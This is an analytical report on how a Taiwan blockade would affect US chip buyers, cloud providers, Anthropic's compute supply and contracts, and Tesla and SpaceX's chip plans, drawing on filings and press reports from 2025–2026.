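TSMC was still planning its own packaging in Arizona in December 2025, so it is unlikely to have handled large volumes there a year later. Another packaging company could have moved faster. Nvidia says in its *2026 Annual Report* that it is investing in specialised equipment and processes to support domestic production, but does not say whether these include packaging. It also warns of possible delays and says its progress depends on how quickly American suppliers can increase output.

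The gap affects AI chips most directly, because they rely on advanced packaging. Apple's position is harder to judge, because its passages on suppliers do not show where the processors it buys from Arizona are packaged. Apple also needs factories to build its phones, and partners mainly in Asia do the final assembly of almost all its hardware. If Apple got finished processors from Arizona, it could still ship them to a phone factory in India during a blockade of Taiwan, provided the factory had all the other parts.

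### Tariffs as the main motive

Mickle's account of the talks between Huang and Wei is the most direct evidence of why Nvidia ordered more chips from Arizona. It comes from two people familiar with the conversations. Huang was worried about tariffs, and the order helped both men avoid something they disliked. Huang may also have been thinking about a blockade, since he had heard the CIA's warning and Trump had just raised the danger with him, but the order made sense even if he did not believe in that danger.

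Industry executives say American chips cost over 25% more, while the tariff Lutnick threatened would have doubled the price of imported ones. If the tariff threat was credible and TSMC had American chips to sell, even a manager who thought an attack on Taiwan was impossible would have wanted them.

Apple gives tariffs far more space than conflict in the risk factor that covers both. It describes the new tariffs of 2025, the places affected and an open government investigation into chip imports, but covers war or blockade only in one general sentence about geopolitical tensions. A company following the SEC's rules would be likely to write it this way, because the tariffs were already costing companies money. The difference still suggests that managers had to spend more of their time on tariffs that year.

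Government pressure and fear of a blockade overlap as motives, because Trump justified the tariffs partly by the danger to Taiwan. He was trying to make companies pay for a risk they had treated as remote. That policy could make the industry safer even if no executive changed their mind about China. But companies would still be free to do the minimum, such as buying processors made in Arizona and having them packaged in Taiwan.

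A firm planning for a blockade would pay for packaging outside Taiwan, keep finished chips outside Asia and have a second foundry test its most important designs. The tariff threats did not obviously reward any of these steps. Among the four firms, the closest example on record of the third step is Apple's talks with Intel, which were at an early stage. A chip designer could be taking the first two steps without announcing it, but Nvidia's disclosures about its finished goods and Mickle's reporting on its packaging suggest that Nvidia is taking neither.

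Apple and AMD made their promises in Phoenix in December 2022, before Trump threatened tariffs, so something else must explain them, possibly subsidies and a visit from President Biden. The companies placed few new orders after the 2023 briefing and made larger promises once tariffs were likely, so the threat of tariffs seems to have influenced them more than the intelligence did.

### Nvidia and AMD spend more in Taiwan

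Nvidia and AMD are expanding in Taiwan while they add suppliers in the United States. Huang plans for Nvidia to spend $150 billion a year on the island, at least ten times what it spent there five years earlier. AMD's Lisa Su has announced that the company will invest more than $10 billion in Taiwan's AI industry, according to Blanchard and colleagues.

Huang's figure of $150 billion for spending in Taiwan is surprisingly large next to Nvidia's accounts. The company's total cost of revenue was running at about $96 billion a year in the quarter to July 2026, including memory from South Korea and anything it buys in the United States. To reach $150 billion in Taiwan alone, Nvidia would have to grow a great deal or count spending outside cost of revenue, such as deposits and inventory for future products. The figure is therefore better read as an ambition than as a measure of current purchases,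 though it does show that Huang expects most of the growth to be in Taiwan.

If Nvidia spent $50 billion a year in the United States and $150 billion in Taiwan, a quarter of that spending would be outside Taiwan. A blockade would still interrupt at least ten times as much Nvidia business in Taiwan as it would have five years earlier.

Nvidia has also come to depend more on Taiwanese companies for its sales. Customers with headquarters in Taiwan accounted for $27.0 billion of revenue in the quarter to July 2026, or 28% of the total, up from $8.9 billion, or 19%, a year earlier. Most of them are probably server makers, which build the chips into machines for cloud providers. Nvidia cautions that these customers may take delivery elsewhere, so the figure doesn't measure shipments to the island. But a Taiwanese server maker with factories in Mexico would still have its senior managers and perhaps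 its bank accounts in Taipei, so during a blockade it could struggle to pay for chips or decide where to send them.

This spending makes commercial sense. TSMC makes its most advanced chips in Taiwan first, and the companies that package them and build the servers are nearby. If Nvidia held back its growth there while AMD expanded, it could lose sales every year to reduce its exposure to a crisis that might never happen. A careful board could accept the risk, but it should want more protection elsewhere as the amount at stake grows.

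Huang was asked about security at a news conference during the Computex trade show in Taipei in June 2026. Taiwan's defence ministry reported 79 Chinese warplanes near the island during the four-day show. Blanchard and colleagues write that Huang "batted away" the question. He called for redundant supply chains and pointed out that Taiwanese technology companies were investing in the United States, but added that this "doesn't change the fact that Taiwan is incredible at manufacturing" and called the island "the epicentre of the ecosystem".

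Huang was speaking at a news conference in Taipei, with many of Nvidia's Taiwanese suppliers exhibiting nearby. He could hardly have described a plan for losing them, such as an evacuation or a reserve of chips, without alarming them. His answer does fit what Nvidia has been doing, which is adding some American production while still relying on Taiwan for most of its growth.

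## Cloud providers and the AI labs that rent from them

Amazon, Microsoft and Google buy many of the AI chips that Nvidia and AMD sell, and design some of their own. They install the chips in data centres and rent out the computing capacity. AI labs rent a great deal of it. A lab can therefore depend on Taiwan without placing an order there, and it has less say than a chip designer over where TSMC makes and packages the chips.

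### How a supply cut would reach a lab

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, described its computing supply in detail in a registration statement (S-1) filed on 26 October 2026. It rents computing capacity mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and also from Elon Musk's SpaceX, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Its models run on Nvidia and AMD processors, Google's AI chips (TPUs) and Amazon's (Trainium).

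TSMC makes most of these chips, whichever company's name is on them. Amazon is the least open about its supplier. Fortune's *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (2025) reported that Amazon didn't disclose who manufactured Trainium3 when it launched the chip in December 2025. Amazon had previously used TSMC, Marvell and Intel for its data centre chips. Marvell has no leading-edge factory of its own, so TSMC may well make the chips ordered from Marvell too.

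During a blockade of Taiwan, the machines that a lab already rents in the United States would keep running. New machines would also keep arriving for a while, because some chips would already be in server factories outside Taiwan or in partly equipped data centres. The cloud provider would first tell the lab that new capacity was late, and some weeks later that it wasn't coming.

In a blockade, a fast-growing lab could lose more chips to missed deliveries than to breakdowns. Suppose, as an invented example, that a lab rents 100,000 chips and expects another 10,000 every month. Three months of deliveries have already left Taiwan when the blockade starts. Each month 0.5% of the lab's chips fail, and there are no spares. After a year the lab has about 123,000 working chips, more than it started with, but it had planned for 220,000 and may have signed contracts with customers on that basis. Of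 the 97,000 missing chips, 90,000 were never delivered and about 7,000 broke down. A lab that had not planned to grow and received no deliveries would lose about 6% of its chips over the year.

Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third, a rise of about 77% (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026). Spending is only a rough guide to the number of chips, since prices and contracts change, but a lab whose bill rises that much in three months is relying heavily on machines it did not have before. Anthropic warns in its S-1 filing that even a brief shortage of compute could make it fall behind quickly (凤凰网, *Anthropic招股书自曝五大风险*, 2026).

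That warning fits a shortage at one company better than it fits a Taiwan crisis, which would also hit Anthropic's competitors. In a crisis, labs with the most machines already installed and labs whose parent companies own the data centres would have an advantage.

Anthropic is also a long way down the queue for whatever chips are still available. TSMC would first divide the output of its plants outside Taiwan among chip designers, the designers would divide their share among cloud providers, and the cloud providers would decide how much to pass on. In the S-1, Anthropic warns that its three main suppliers are also its competitors and could "prioritize their own compute needs". All three have some reason to look after Anthropic, because they have invested in it and buy its models. But Amazon's cloud business had about $578 billion of unfulfilled signed orders at the end of September 2026,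 and Anthropic accounts for only about 19% of them. In a blockade, Amazon would have to leave many customers with equally valid contracts short of computing capacity.

### Data centres, staff and suppliers on the island

Cloud providers also have buildings and employees in Taiwan. CSET examined these in its 2025 study of 17 US technology companies' links to the island. It chose companies that had supported Ukraine after Russia's 2022 invasion, because it wanted to judge how they might behave in a Taiwan crisis. The list includes Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX, but not Meta, Nvidia or any independent AI lab.

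CSET combined data on new foreign investment, research sites, data centres, suppliers, revenue and job advertisements. It found that four companies had deeper ties to Taiwan than the other 13:

| Company | Data centre in Taiwan | Research there | Manufacturing partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes, mainly hardware | Several local hardware makers; extent unclear |
| Microsoft | Yes, opened recently | Yes | About a third of its top 100 suppliers are Taiwanese-owned or based there |
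| Amazon | Yes, opened recently | Some | A small percentage are based there |
| Apple | Reportedly being developed | Yes | About a quarter of suppliers make components there |

Google seems to have the largest presence. It has invested the most and probably employs the most people, though CSET had to estimate workforces from media reports and job advertisements. Advertisements show where a company is hiring, which may not be where its existing staff work.

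The supplier figures are a poor guide to how much a company would lose in a blockade, because they give a cable maker the same weight as TSMC. Only a small percentage of Amazon's manufacturing partners are in Taiwan, but if one of them makes all its AI processors, Amazon could be as exposed as Microsoft. CSET's study did not cover chip dependence, though CSET called it one of the most acute hazards.

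This also limits CSET's conclusion that the overall risk from these companies' operations in Taiwan is small compared with the risk from their business in China. The conclusion covers offices, data centres and other local ties. A company could lose its Taipei office with little effect on revenue and still be unable to expand anywhere because it had no new chips.

Backup generators can keep a data centre in Taiwan running for days during a power cut, but they need fuel, which would be scarce in a blockade. A cloud provider would need to decide beforehand which customers' data to copy abroad and what event would trigger the copying. It would have to start early, because moving large amounts of data takes time and depends on undersea cables that China could cut.

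Cloud providers have an advantage over manufacturers in a Taiwan crisis because they already run data centres in many countries and can shift computing work between them. The software and staff that handle ordinary breakdowns could also handle much of the loss of data centres in Taiwan. Providers couldn't move their research staff in Taiwan the same way, since most of them probably live there permanently.

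Most of the companies that do business in both China and Taiwan have stronger links to China. CSET infers that this could make them more reluctant to help Taiwan than they were to help Ukraine. Of the 17 companies, only Google appears to have a stronger presence in Taiwan. CSET adds that reputation, public pressure and a company's values would also affect its decision, so a list of assets isn't enough to predict it.

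The same conflict of interest could delay a company's own precautions. Moving data out of Taipei or sending staff home would be visible, and Beijing might treat it as taking sides. A company with a large business in China would be tempted to wait for clearer evidence of a blockade, and flights might stop before it acted. A plan with fixed triggers would help, because managers would have decided what to do before they came under pressure from Chinese officials or colleagues in Shanghai.

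Some of the 17 companies expanded in Taiwan even as Chinese pressure on the island grew. CSET attributes the investments to Taiwan's strengths in innovation and production. The investments are evidence that these companies considered the benefits worth the risk, and a company can reasonably think so and still have a good evacuation plan.

### Cloud providers' options for other chips

Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, file annual reports under the same SEC rules as Apple and Nvidia, so even a detailed passage on Taiwan in one of these reports would show little more than that the company is aware of the risk. Chip orders are a better place to look for signs that a company has spent money to prepare.

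A cloud provider that designs its own chips can approach a foundry about making them, while one that buys only from Nvidia has to accept Nvidia's choice of foundry. Amazon has worked with Intel before, and if its engineers have already taken one design through Intel's process, they know more about the delays and errors to expect with the next. Amazon would still have to redesign Trainium3 for Intel before it could use Intel as a second source for the chip.

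Spare stock seems less likely because supply is so tight. Microsoft told investors in late October 2026 that some of the AI capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late, Sean reports. A company waiting for chips in peacetime has customers for every machine it can switch on, while a reserve in a warehouse would earn nothing. Cloud providers could still keep small reserves of spare parts for repairs, which would cost much less than a reserve for growth and keep existing customers online for longer.

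### Anthropic's warning about TSMC and Taiwan

Anthropic's S-1 contains a much more specific warning than Nvidia's and Apple's annual reports. Anthropic writes that most of the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity is in Taiwan, mainly at TSMC, and that this exposes it to earthquakes, typhoons and geopolitical tensions in Asia. It adds that any restriction or delay in the supply of advanced chips from Taiwan or TSMC would harm its business. This account is based on the long Chinese extract that 鲍 published in *Anthropic IPO招股书八大看点*.

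According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic's filing also lists military conflict, a blockade, trade restrictions and economic coercion in the Taiwan Strait among the events that could severely disrupt the supply of advanced chips for years. Nvidia's annual report doesn't describe a blockade.

If an AI lab had to go "for years" without new chips, the several months of stock in McKinsey's 2022 study would run out far too soon. A lab that takes its own warning seriously would therefore also need suppliers outside Taiwan, or a plan for running its business on the machines it already has.

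Anthropic may have found it easier than Nvidia to be frank. Its lawyers were writing a first filing in 2026, when Chinese patrols were in the news, while an established company usually starts from last year's text. Anthropic gets most of its chips through other companies, so it had fewer Taiwanese business partners to offend. Taiwan's public broadcaster reported the warning within a day and put it in the headline (翁, 2026, *Anthropic遞交IPO上市申請 文件指晶片集中台灣具重大風險*).

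Anthropic also writes in the filing that TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand, and that Anthropic hasn't always received enough chips on time as a result. This is stronger evidence of awareness of the risk than a warning about a war, because managers who have had to wait for chips know how a shortage affects their plans.

The other weak point is the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of it. Anthropic warns that they may not expand fast enough, especially if a large customer or competitor reserves nearly all their output. In *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center*, an article on the technology news site Digitimes, Chen (2026) describes the small group of suppliers behind Anthropic's capacity as mostly East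 Asian.

A Taiwan crisis would probably reverse the memory shortage at first. If TSMC stopped shipping processors, memory makers would have fewer customers able to use their products. A lab that had paid to secure extra memory would have protected itself against the wrong shortage. This would not hold if a wider war reached South Korea's ports or Micron's plants in Taiwan.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an audience at Davos that selling advanced AI chips to China was a blunder with "incredible national security implications", according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. His remark gives little indication of how Anthropic would manage if chips stopped leaving Taiwan.

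### Four kinds of chip from one foundry

Anthropic has taken two steps to depend less on any one supplier. It spent years building software that assigns work across chip types and different companies' data centres. It has also begun a programme, Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic leases the compute from them. Forlini reports that Anthropic expects Direct to make up a growing share of its compute investment.

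Both measures are expensive, and they protect mainly against problems with a cloud provider or a chip designer. If Amazon raised its prices or Nvidia had a faulty product, Anthropic could move work elsewhere. But a Taiwan crisis could disrupt the supply of several of the four kinds of chip at once, because most of them come from the same foundry.

In an invented example, four suppliers each have a 5% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, so the chance of losing all four is about 1 in 160,000. If there is also a 2% chance that a blockade stops all four at once, the chance of losing all four rises to about 1 in 50. Adding a fifth supplier that also uses TSMC's Taiwanese plants would hardly change that risk.

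The software would still be useful during a blockade. Anthropic could use whatever machines its suppliers had left, and if too many Trainium chips broke down, it could move their work to Google's TPUs. A lab whose models run on only one type of chip would have to find more of that type.

Direct could help because a data centre partner that doesn't develop its own AI models has no use for the chips except to rent them out, and is therefore less likely than Google to want them back in a shortage. Anthropic could also ask these partners to keep spare parts on site. But Direct doesn't give Anthropic a new source of processors. Its largest infrastructure partner in 2026 is Broadcom, which could provide $42 billion of financing. Broadcom helps Google design its TPUs and relies on TSMC to make its most advanced chips.

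Forlini does not connect either measure to Taiwan. Anthropic presents Direct as a way to depend less on its competitors and save money in the long term. As with Nvidia's orders from Arizona, spending for another reason might leave a lab slightly safer in a blockade.

### Compute commitments of over $900 billion

Published totals for Anthropic's future compute spending differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. Forlini gives $542 billion to $567 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. The totals probably include different items, since Forlini's range rises to about $790 billion to $810 billion when SpaceX (up to $120.5 billion) and rent for Anthropic Direct ($125.2 billion) are added.

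Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November put its total commitments at $900.9 billion, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion of that is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and about half the total is due before the end of 2030. An amendment eight days earlier had left out a further $125 billion to $150 billion of Google TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, which brings the total to more than $1 trillion.

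The largest rental contracts differ in how Anthropic can get out of them. The figures for the three cloud providers come from Sean, and the terms for SpaceX from Forlini and 凤凰网:

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | How Anthropic can pay less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays the difference if it spends less than the minimum |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract and doesn't put it right |
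| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft breaks the contract, or for any block of capacity it hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 | On 90 days' notice |

Anthropic's contracts with the three cloud providers give it a better claim to scarce capacity than customers without contracts have, but they don't guarantee that the chips will exist. If a blockade prevented Microsoft from delivering, Anthropic could cancel that capacity and keep its money, but it would still lack the machines. Suing might achieve little, since commercial contracts commonly excuse suppliers when war prevents delivery.

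The SpaceX contract may be less secure than the others in a shortage. 凤凰网 describes the 90 days' notice as a way for Anthropic to end the contract. If SpaceX has the same right, it could take the machines back within three months for its own AI models.

Sean calculates that Anthropic pays its cloud providers only as they deliver capacity, so a large part of its bill would stop growing in a blockade. Anthropic held $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September and could borrow another $14.8 billion. Together, these cover about twice its commitments for the following year, before any money it raises from selling shares.

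The worst financial outcome would be a recession in which customers cut their spending while Anthropic still owed minimum payments for machines it had already received. Amodei has described planning for something similar. At a conference in December 2025, he said that Anthropic has to arrange compute years before it knows what it will earn, and that it bases its commitments on a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it has about a 90% chance of exceeding.

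This is serious contingency planning for too little demand, but a Taiwan crisis would more likely leave Anthropic short of chips, at least once the stock outside the island ran out. Caution about demand could make that shortage worse, because a lab that rents fewer machines than it expects to need has less spare capacity when deliveries stop, and the cash it saved would help only if chips were still for sale.

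### Who would get the remaining compute

An AI lab has one advantage over a phone maker in a chip shortage because it can change what its existing machines do. It uses some to serve customers and others to train new models or run experiments. If deliveries stopped, it could serve more customers by pausing research.

On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's S-1, the company's main business plan is to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and it claims that it would lose to its competitors without this. Pausing research would therefore protect this year's revenue at the expense of what the company considers its future. A rationing plan would need to set a minimum for research in advance, because in a crisis customers would complain every day and nobody outside the company would push to keep research going.

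Choosing among customers would be difficult too. According to 凤凰网, five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and some of them also compete with it. Serving those five first would bring in the most money for the least effort, but it would also mean supporting competitors while hospitals or small firms waited.

Older models also take up capacity. Anthropic tells investors that it may keep them running longer out of concern for the models' own welfare, and that this would use compute it could otherwise devote to its newest models. The lost capacity is modest in normal times, but in a long shortage managers would have to decide whether to keep the commitment, and they would decide better if they had discussed it before customers were affected.

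Anthropic has some experience of cutting off customers quickly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended all customer access to them and restored it after the government lifted the restrictions, Zhou reports. Because every customer lost access to the same models, the episode did not test whether Anthropic could choose fairly among customers. The suspension also freed up machines, whereas a supply cut would leave the company short of them.

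A training run already under way would probably survive a blockade, because its machines would be outside Taiwan and developers regularly save copies of a model during training so that they can restart after a breakdown. The bigger danger is that managers might reassign the machines to serving customers. To protect a run, a lab would have to reserve its machines for a fixed time, along with enough spares to replace those that failed.

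Training runs planned for chips that had not arrived would be disrupted more. A lab could train a smaller model, or train the same model on fewer chips. A run that needs three months on 100,000 chips would take about six months on 50,000, and probably longer if the smaller group had trouble holding the model in memory. Researchers would need some warning to prepare for either option. If the plan was to tell them about a blockade only when deliveries stopped, they would lose weeks they could have used to adjust.

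Government decisions could override any of these plans. In the RAND exercise, the industry team wanted officials to decide who got scarce chips. Anthropic might not do well under that arrangement. The US government declared it a supply chain risk in February 2026 after a dispute over military uses of Claude, and Anthropic sued. Relations could be much better by the time of a crisis, but Anthropic would have reason to be careful about relying on the government's help.

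Anthropic warns investors that US data centres could be physically attacked, including in response to geopolitical events. If a conflict over Taiwan led to sabotage in the United States, a lab could lose existing capacity just when it was unable to replace it. Spreading work among several companies' data centres reduces this risk, because no single attack would destroy all of them.

### OpenAI's delayed filing and TSMC's investment

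Investors will probably have to wait longer for a comparable document from OpenAI. The company has put off its share sale until 2027, according to a CNN report cited by 翁. If its registration statement disclosed how much of its future capacity would use chips both made and packaged outside Taiwan, outsiders could estimate how much it could grow during a blockade.

The foundry TSMC may soon be a shareholder in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Its board approved investments of up to $500 million in each lab in November 2026, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. That is a small amount for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $500 million on compute and infrastructure in about five days.

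The investment could still give the labs a more direct relationship with TSMC, which makes most of their chips. They now deal with it mostly through Nvidia, Google or Amazon. Direct contact might get them earlier news of a shortage, or make TSMC more receptive when they ask for capacity in Arizona. TSMC would also have a financial reason to keep them supplied, but it could do little during a blockade, because the chips it had made for them would be stuck in Taiwan.

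## Tesla and SpaceX: purchases linked to fear of a Taiwan conflict

Tesla is the clearest public case of a company committing money to chips because of the danger to Taiwan itself. In July 2025 it signed a contract with Samsung for chips from the plant in Taylor, Texas. Three people familiar with the deal told Mickle that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had pursued it because he was concerned about a potential attack on Taiwan. Musk also runs SpaceX, which has owned the AI lab xAI since February 2026. SpaceX plans to build a chip plant in Texas with Tesla and Intel, but it has decided to build its new data centres entirely with Nvidia's chips, which TSMC makes mostly in Taiwan.

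### The Samsung contract

Tesla's $16.5 billion contract with Samsung covers a chip called AI6 through 2033, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026* (2026). If deliveries begin in 2027, that averages about $2.4 billion a year. Tesla was the first customer for Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas. Samsung badly needed a customer because it had already scaled back its plans in the state and lost part of its government grant.

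Samsung will also use its Taylor plant to make AI5, an earlier chip for Tesla's cars, robots and data centres. In July 2026 a Samsung engineer wrote on LinkedIn that the company's version had reached tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory. *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026) reports that the engineer deleted the post after news coverage of it. TSMC will make AI5 as well. *테슬라, AI5 칩 내년 중반 양산⋯삼성 파운드리 반등 기대감* (황, 2026) reports that Musk told analysts the same month that he expected high-volume production around the middle of 2027, and that Samsung was investing tens of billions of dollars in Texas and TSMC was doing the same in Arizona. TSMC's share of the chips will therefore probably come from Arizona rather than Taiwan.

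Reports from late 2026 disagree about when trial production began at Samsung's Taylor plant. In September, 金融界's *三星美国泰勒工厂提前试产特斯拉AI5芯片* (2026) reported that trial production of AI5 had begun, ahead of an opening planned for about November. In November, Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026) reported that trials would start the following month. Samsung may have run its first wafers on one line before starting the rest of the plant. EconoTimes reported on 4 December that Samsung planned to start operating the plant by the end of the year and reach full-scale production in early 2027.

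On any of these accounts, the plant won't produce chips in quantity until about a year and a half after Tesla signed the contract. A blockade at the end of 2026 would come too early for the contract to help much. New chip plants also tend to produce many faulty chips at first, so Tesla can't count on full deliveries from the start.

### Why Musk wanted the deal

Musk's public comments fit what the three people told Mickle. Musk later said on a call with Wall Street analysts that people might be "underweighting some of the geopolitical risks" that would matter greatly in a few years. He did not name Taiwan in the remark that Mickle quotes, and a chief executive defending an expensive contract has reason to stress the danger it guards against. Still, the comment suggests that price was not his only concern.

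Tesla also had ordinary commercial reasons to choose Samsung. TSMC's most advanced plants are almost fully booked, and 金融界 attributes the early start at Samsung's Taylor plant to demand for AI chips, with Tesla pressing for faster expansion. Even without fear of a blockade, a car company might want a second foundry to get more chips and a better price. Samsung needed a customer for Taylor and may have offered good terms.

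Tesla took a risk on quality when it signed with Samsung. Mickle reports that Samsung's technology had fallen behind and that the industry doubted it could catch up. This suggests Tesla had a strong reason to sign, but that reason could as easily have been a low price as fear of war. The plant's location in Texas doesn't show that Tesla feared a war either, since a buyer worried about tariffs would also want chips made there.

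The evidence linking these purchases to fear of a Taiwan conflict comes mainly from three unnamed people, with some support from Musk's own words. It is still stronger than the evidence for such a link in Nvidia's Arizona order, which the people who described it tied to tariffs. Musk could easily have had several motives.

### Terafab, the planned plant in Texas

In March 2026, Musk announced Terafab, a plant that would handle every stage of chipmaking on one site. Intel joined the following month. SpaceX describes two kinds of chip, one for Tesla's vehicles and Optimus robots and the other for data centres that SpaceX wants to put in orbit, according to Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done*. The goal is to make enough computing hardware each year to draw one terawatt of power. That is about 700 times SpaceX's total computing capacity at the end of June 2026,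 which was 1.4 gigawatts.

In August, SpaceX and Tesla chose a site in Grimes County, near Houston. Stimson (2026), in *SpaceX and Tesla choose Texas for AI chip manufacturing plant*, reports that Musk expects the plant to be the largest building on Earth. The costs quoted for it range from millions of dollars to more than a hundred billion, because they cover very different things:

| Amount | What it covers |
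|---|---|
| $25 billion | The project as Musk announced it in March 2026 |
| $16.8 billion | Initial spending, as reported in August 2026 |
| $55 billion | The first phases, according to county filings |
| $119 billion | The full plant, according to county filings |
| $40 million | Property due on the site in 2026 |
| About $10 million | The price of abandoning the project now, under the county agreement |

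The first figure comes from Electrek and the second from Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026). The rest come from *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by the investor newsletter capefearadvisors, which examined the county's papers. The two smallest amounts are the best guide to how committed SpaceX is today. It can still walk away for $10 million, so it has not yet taken a measure nearly as costly as the headlines suggest, although leaving will cost more as it builds.

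Since the summer, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, has confirmed that Intel will stay in the project and license its next manufacturing process, 14A, while Musk's team builds and runs the plant. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026) also relays reports that the project has begun ordering equipment from ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. If those orders are firm, SpaceX and Tesla have more money at stake than the county agreement suggests.

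TSMC may join too. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, confirmed on 15 October that the two sides were talking. Chen (2026), in *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab*, calls this the first public acknowledgement. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk*, Wei insisted that TSMC would have to manage the plant. That conflicts with the arrangement Tan described a week earlier, unless the companies divide the site.

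The effect of a Taiwan crisis on the plant would depend on who runs it. TSMC has the best record in the industry, but its plants in Phoenix rely on staff from Taiwan, and a plant it managed in Texas would probably need them too. A plant using Intel's process could keep running without help from Taiwan. But Musk's companies have never run a leading-edge chip plant, and in April Musk said only that Intel's 14A process would probably be "fairly mature" by the time Terafab expanded.

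Terafab would put processors, memory, packaging and testing on one site, so a finished AI chip would not have to pass through Taiwan. The Arizona orders have not removed that dependence. But a company might choose the same design simply to get more chips, sooner and under its own control.

### What SpaceX tells investors

SpaceX filed its S-1 publicly in May 2026, before an initial share sale that raised about $85.7 billion. In the filing, SpaceX says it is planning Terafab because it needs far more AI chips for its orbital data centres than it can get now. It also writes that the future of AI depends on "control of the physical stack", meaning chip factories, data centres and power generation (quoted in Business Chief's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Moves into Chip Manufacturing*). SpaceX does not present the plant as protection against a war in these passages.

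SpaceX does not name Taiwan in the main warnings about chip supply in its *S-1/A*, an amended version of the filing. The company says its direct chip suppliers depend on "a concentrated group" of advanced plants, and it lists "geopolitical tensions affecting fab operations", natural disasters and shortages of raw materials among the things that could interrupt their deliveries. An investor who knows the industry will understand that most of those plants are in Taiwan.

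Anthropic's S-1 is much more explicit about Taiwan than SpaceX's, yet no known Anthropic chip purchase has been linked to fear of a conflict there. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, reportedly signed a $16.5 billion contract at Tesla because of that fear. The wording of a risk factor is evidently a poor guide to how worried a company's leaders are.

In its draft filing, SpaceX said it lacked long-term contracts with "many" of its direct chip suppliers, according to Reuters' *SpaceX targets in-house GPUs as it warns investors of chip supply, costs* (2026). The amended public version says it has no long-term or other material contracts with any of them. SpaceX buys all its graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of AI chip Nvidia is known for, through individual purchase orders.

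A buyer that uses purchase orders can change suppliers quickly, but in a blockade it would have a weaker claim to scarce chips than a buyer with a long-term contract. SpaceX warns that its suppliers also serve its competitors and may put those competitors first.

According to the filing, SpaceX and Tesla had agreed on only a "general framework" for Terafab, with no timetable, budget or financial terms, and neither Tesla nor Intel had to stay in the project. Electrek suspects that Musk rushed the announcement to help sell SpaceX's shares. The choice of a site and Intel's renewed commitment have since made the plant look more serious. The Tom's Hardware article *SpaceX admits it can't find enough chips for orbital AI yet* sensibly advises keeping an S-1's warnings in perspective.

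### What the measures could cover, and when

From the middle of 2027, Tesla could get all its new AI processors from American plants if Samsung makes some of the AI5 chips in Texas, TSMC makes the rest in Arizona and both keep to schedule. Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, would then make AI6. This could leave Tesla fairly well protected from a Taiwan conflict, though it would still depend on Taiwan if Samsung or TSMC packaged the chips there. Chips for cars and robots often use simpler packaging than the largest data centre chips, so Tesla should find packaging elsewhere more easily than Nvidia.

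A car also needs many other chips. Mickle writes that Taiwan makes about a third of the basic chips used in products such as cars, tractors and pacemakers, and according to McKinsey's 2022 study, it made more than half of the memory chips for cars. The contract covers the chip that is hardest to replace, but Tesla could have plenty of AI5 processors from Texas and still be unable to finish a car because it lacked a cheap part from Taiwan.

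SpaceX's data centres have almost no such protection. On its August earnings call, SpaceX (2026) said it expected to have more than 2 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of the year. Musk said the total at the end of 2027 might be closer to 10 gigawatts than 5, and that SpaceX had decided to build exclusively with Nvidia. The lowest figure that fits his description is 7.5 gigawatts, which would require SpaceX to add about 5.5 gigawatts in 2027. A blockade that began in January 2027 would therefore threaten nearly three-quarters of the capacity SpaceX wants by the end of that year, except for what it could build with chips that had already left Taiwan.

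Buying from more chip designers would hardly help SpaceX, because it lacks a second foundry, and Terafab cannot serve as one in 2027. *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) gives 2027 as the target for test chips and 2028 as the next date, presumably for the first production. In the county papers, the years of heavy spending run from 2028 to 2037. If the plant does start in 2028 and makes 1 gigawatt of hardware in its first full year, a thousandth of its goal, that would replace less than a fifth of what SpaceX plans to add in 2027, and SpaceX's needs will presumably have grown by then.

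Terafab might also not make every kind of chip SpaceX needs. Stimson describes its chips as intended for inference (running trained AI models) and for devices such as robots. SpaceX would still need chips to train new models, and it tells investors that it expects to keep buying a significant share of its computing hardware from other companies.

SpaceX reported spending about $15.8 billion on AI computing infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, nearly as much as Tesla's contract with Samsung is worth through 2033. Some of SpaceX's spending went on buildings and power, but the total gives an idea of how fast Musk's companies are adding equipment that depends on Taiwan while they wait for chips from Texas.

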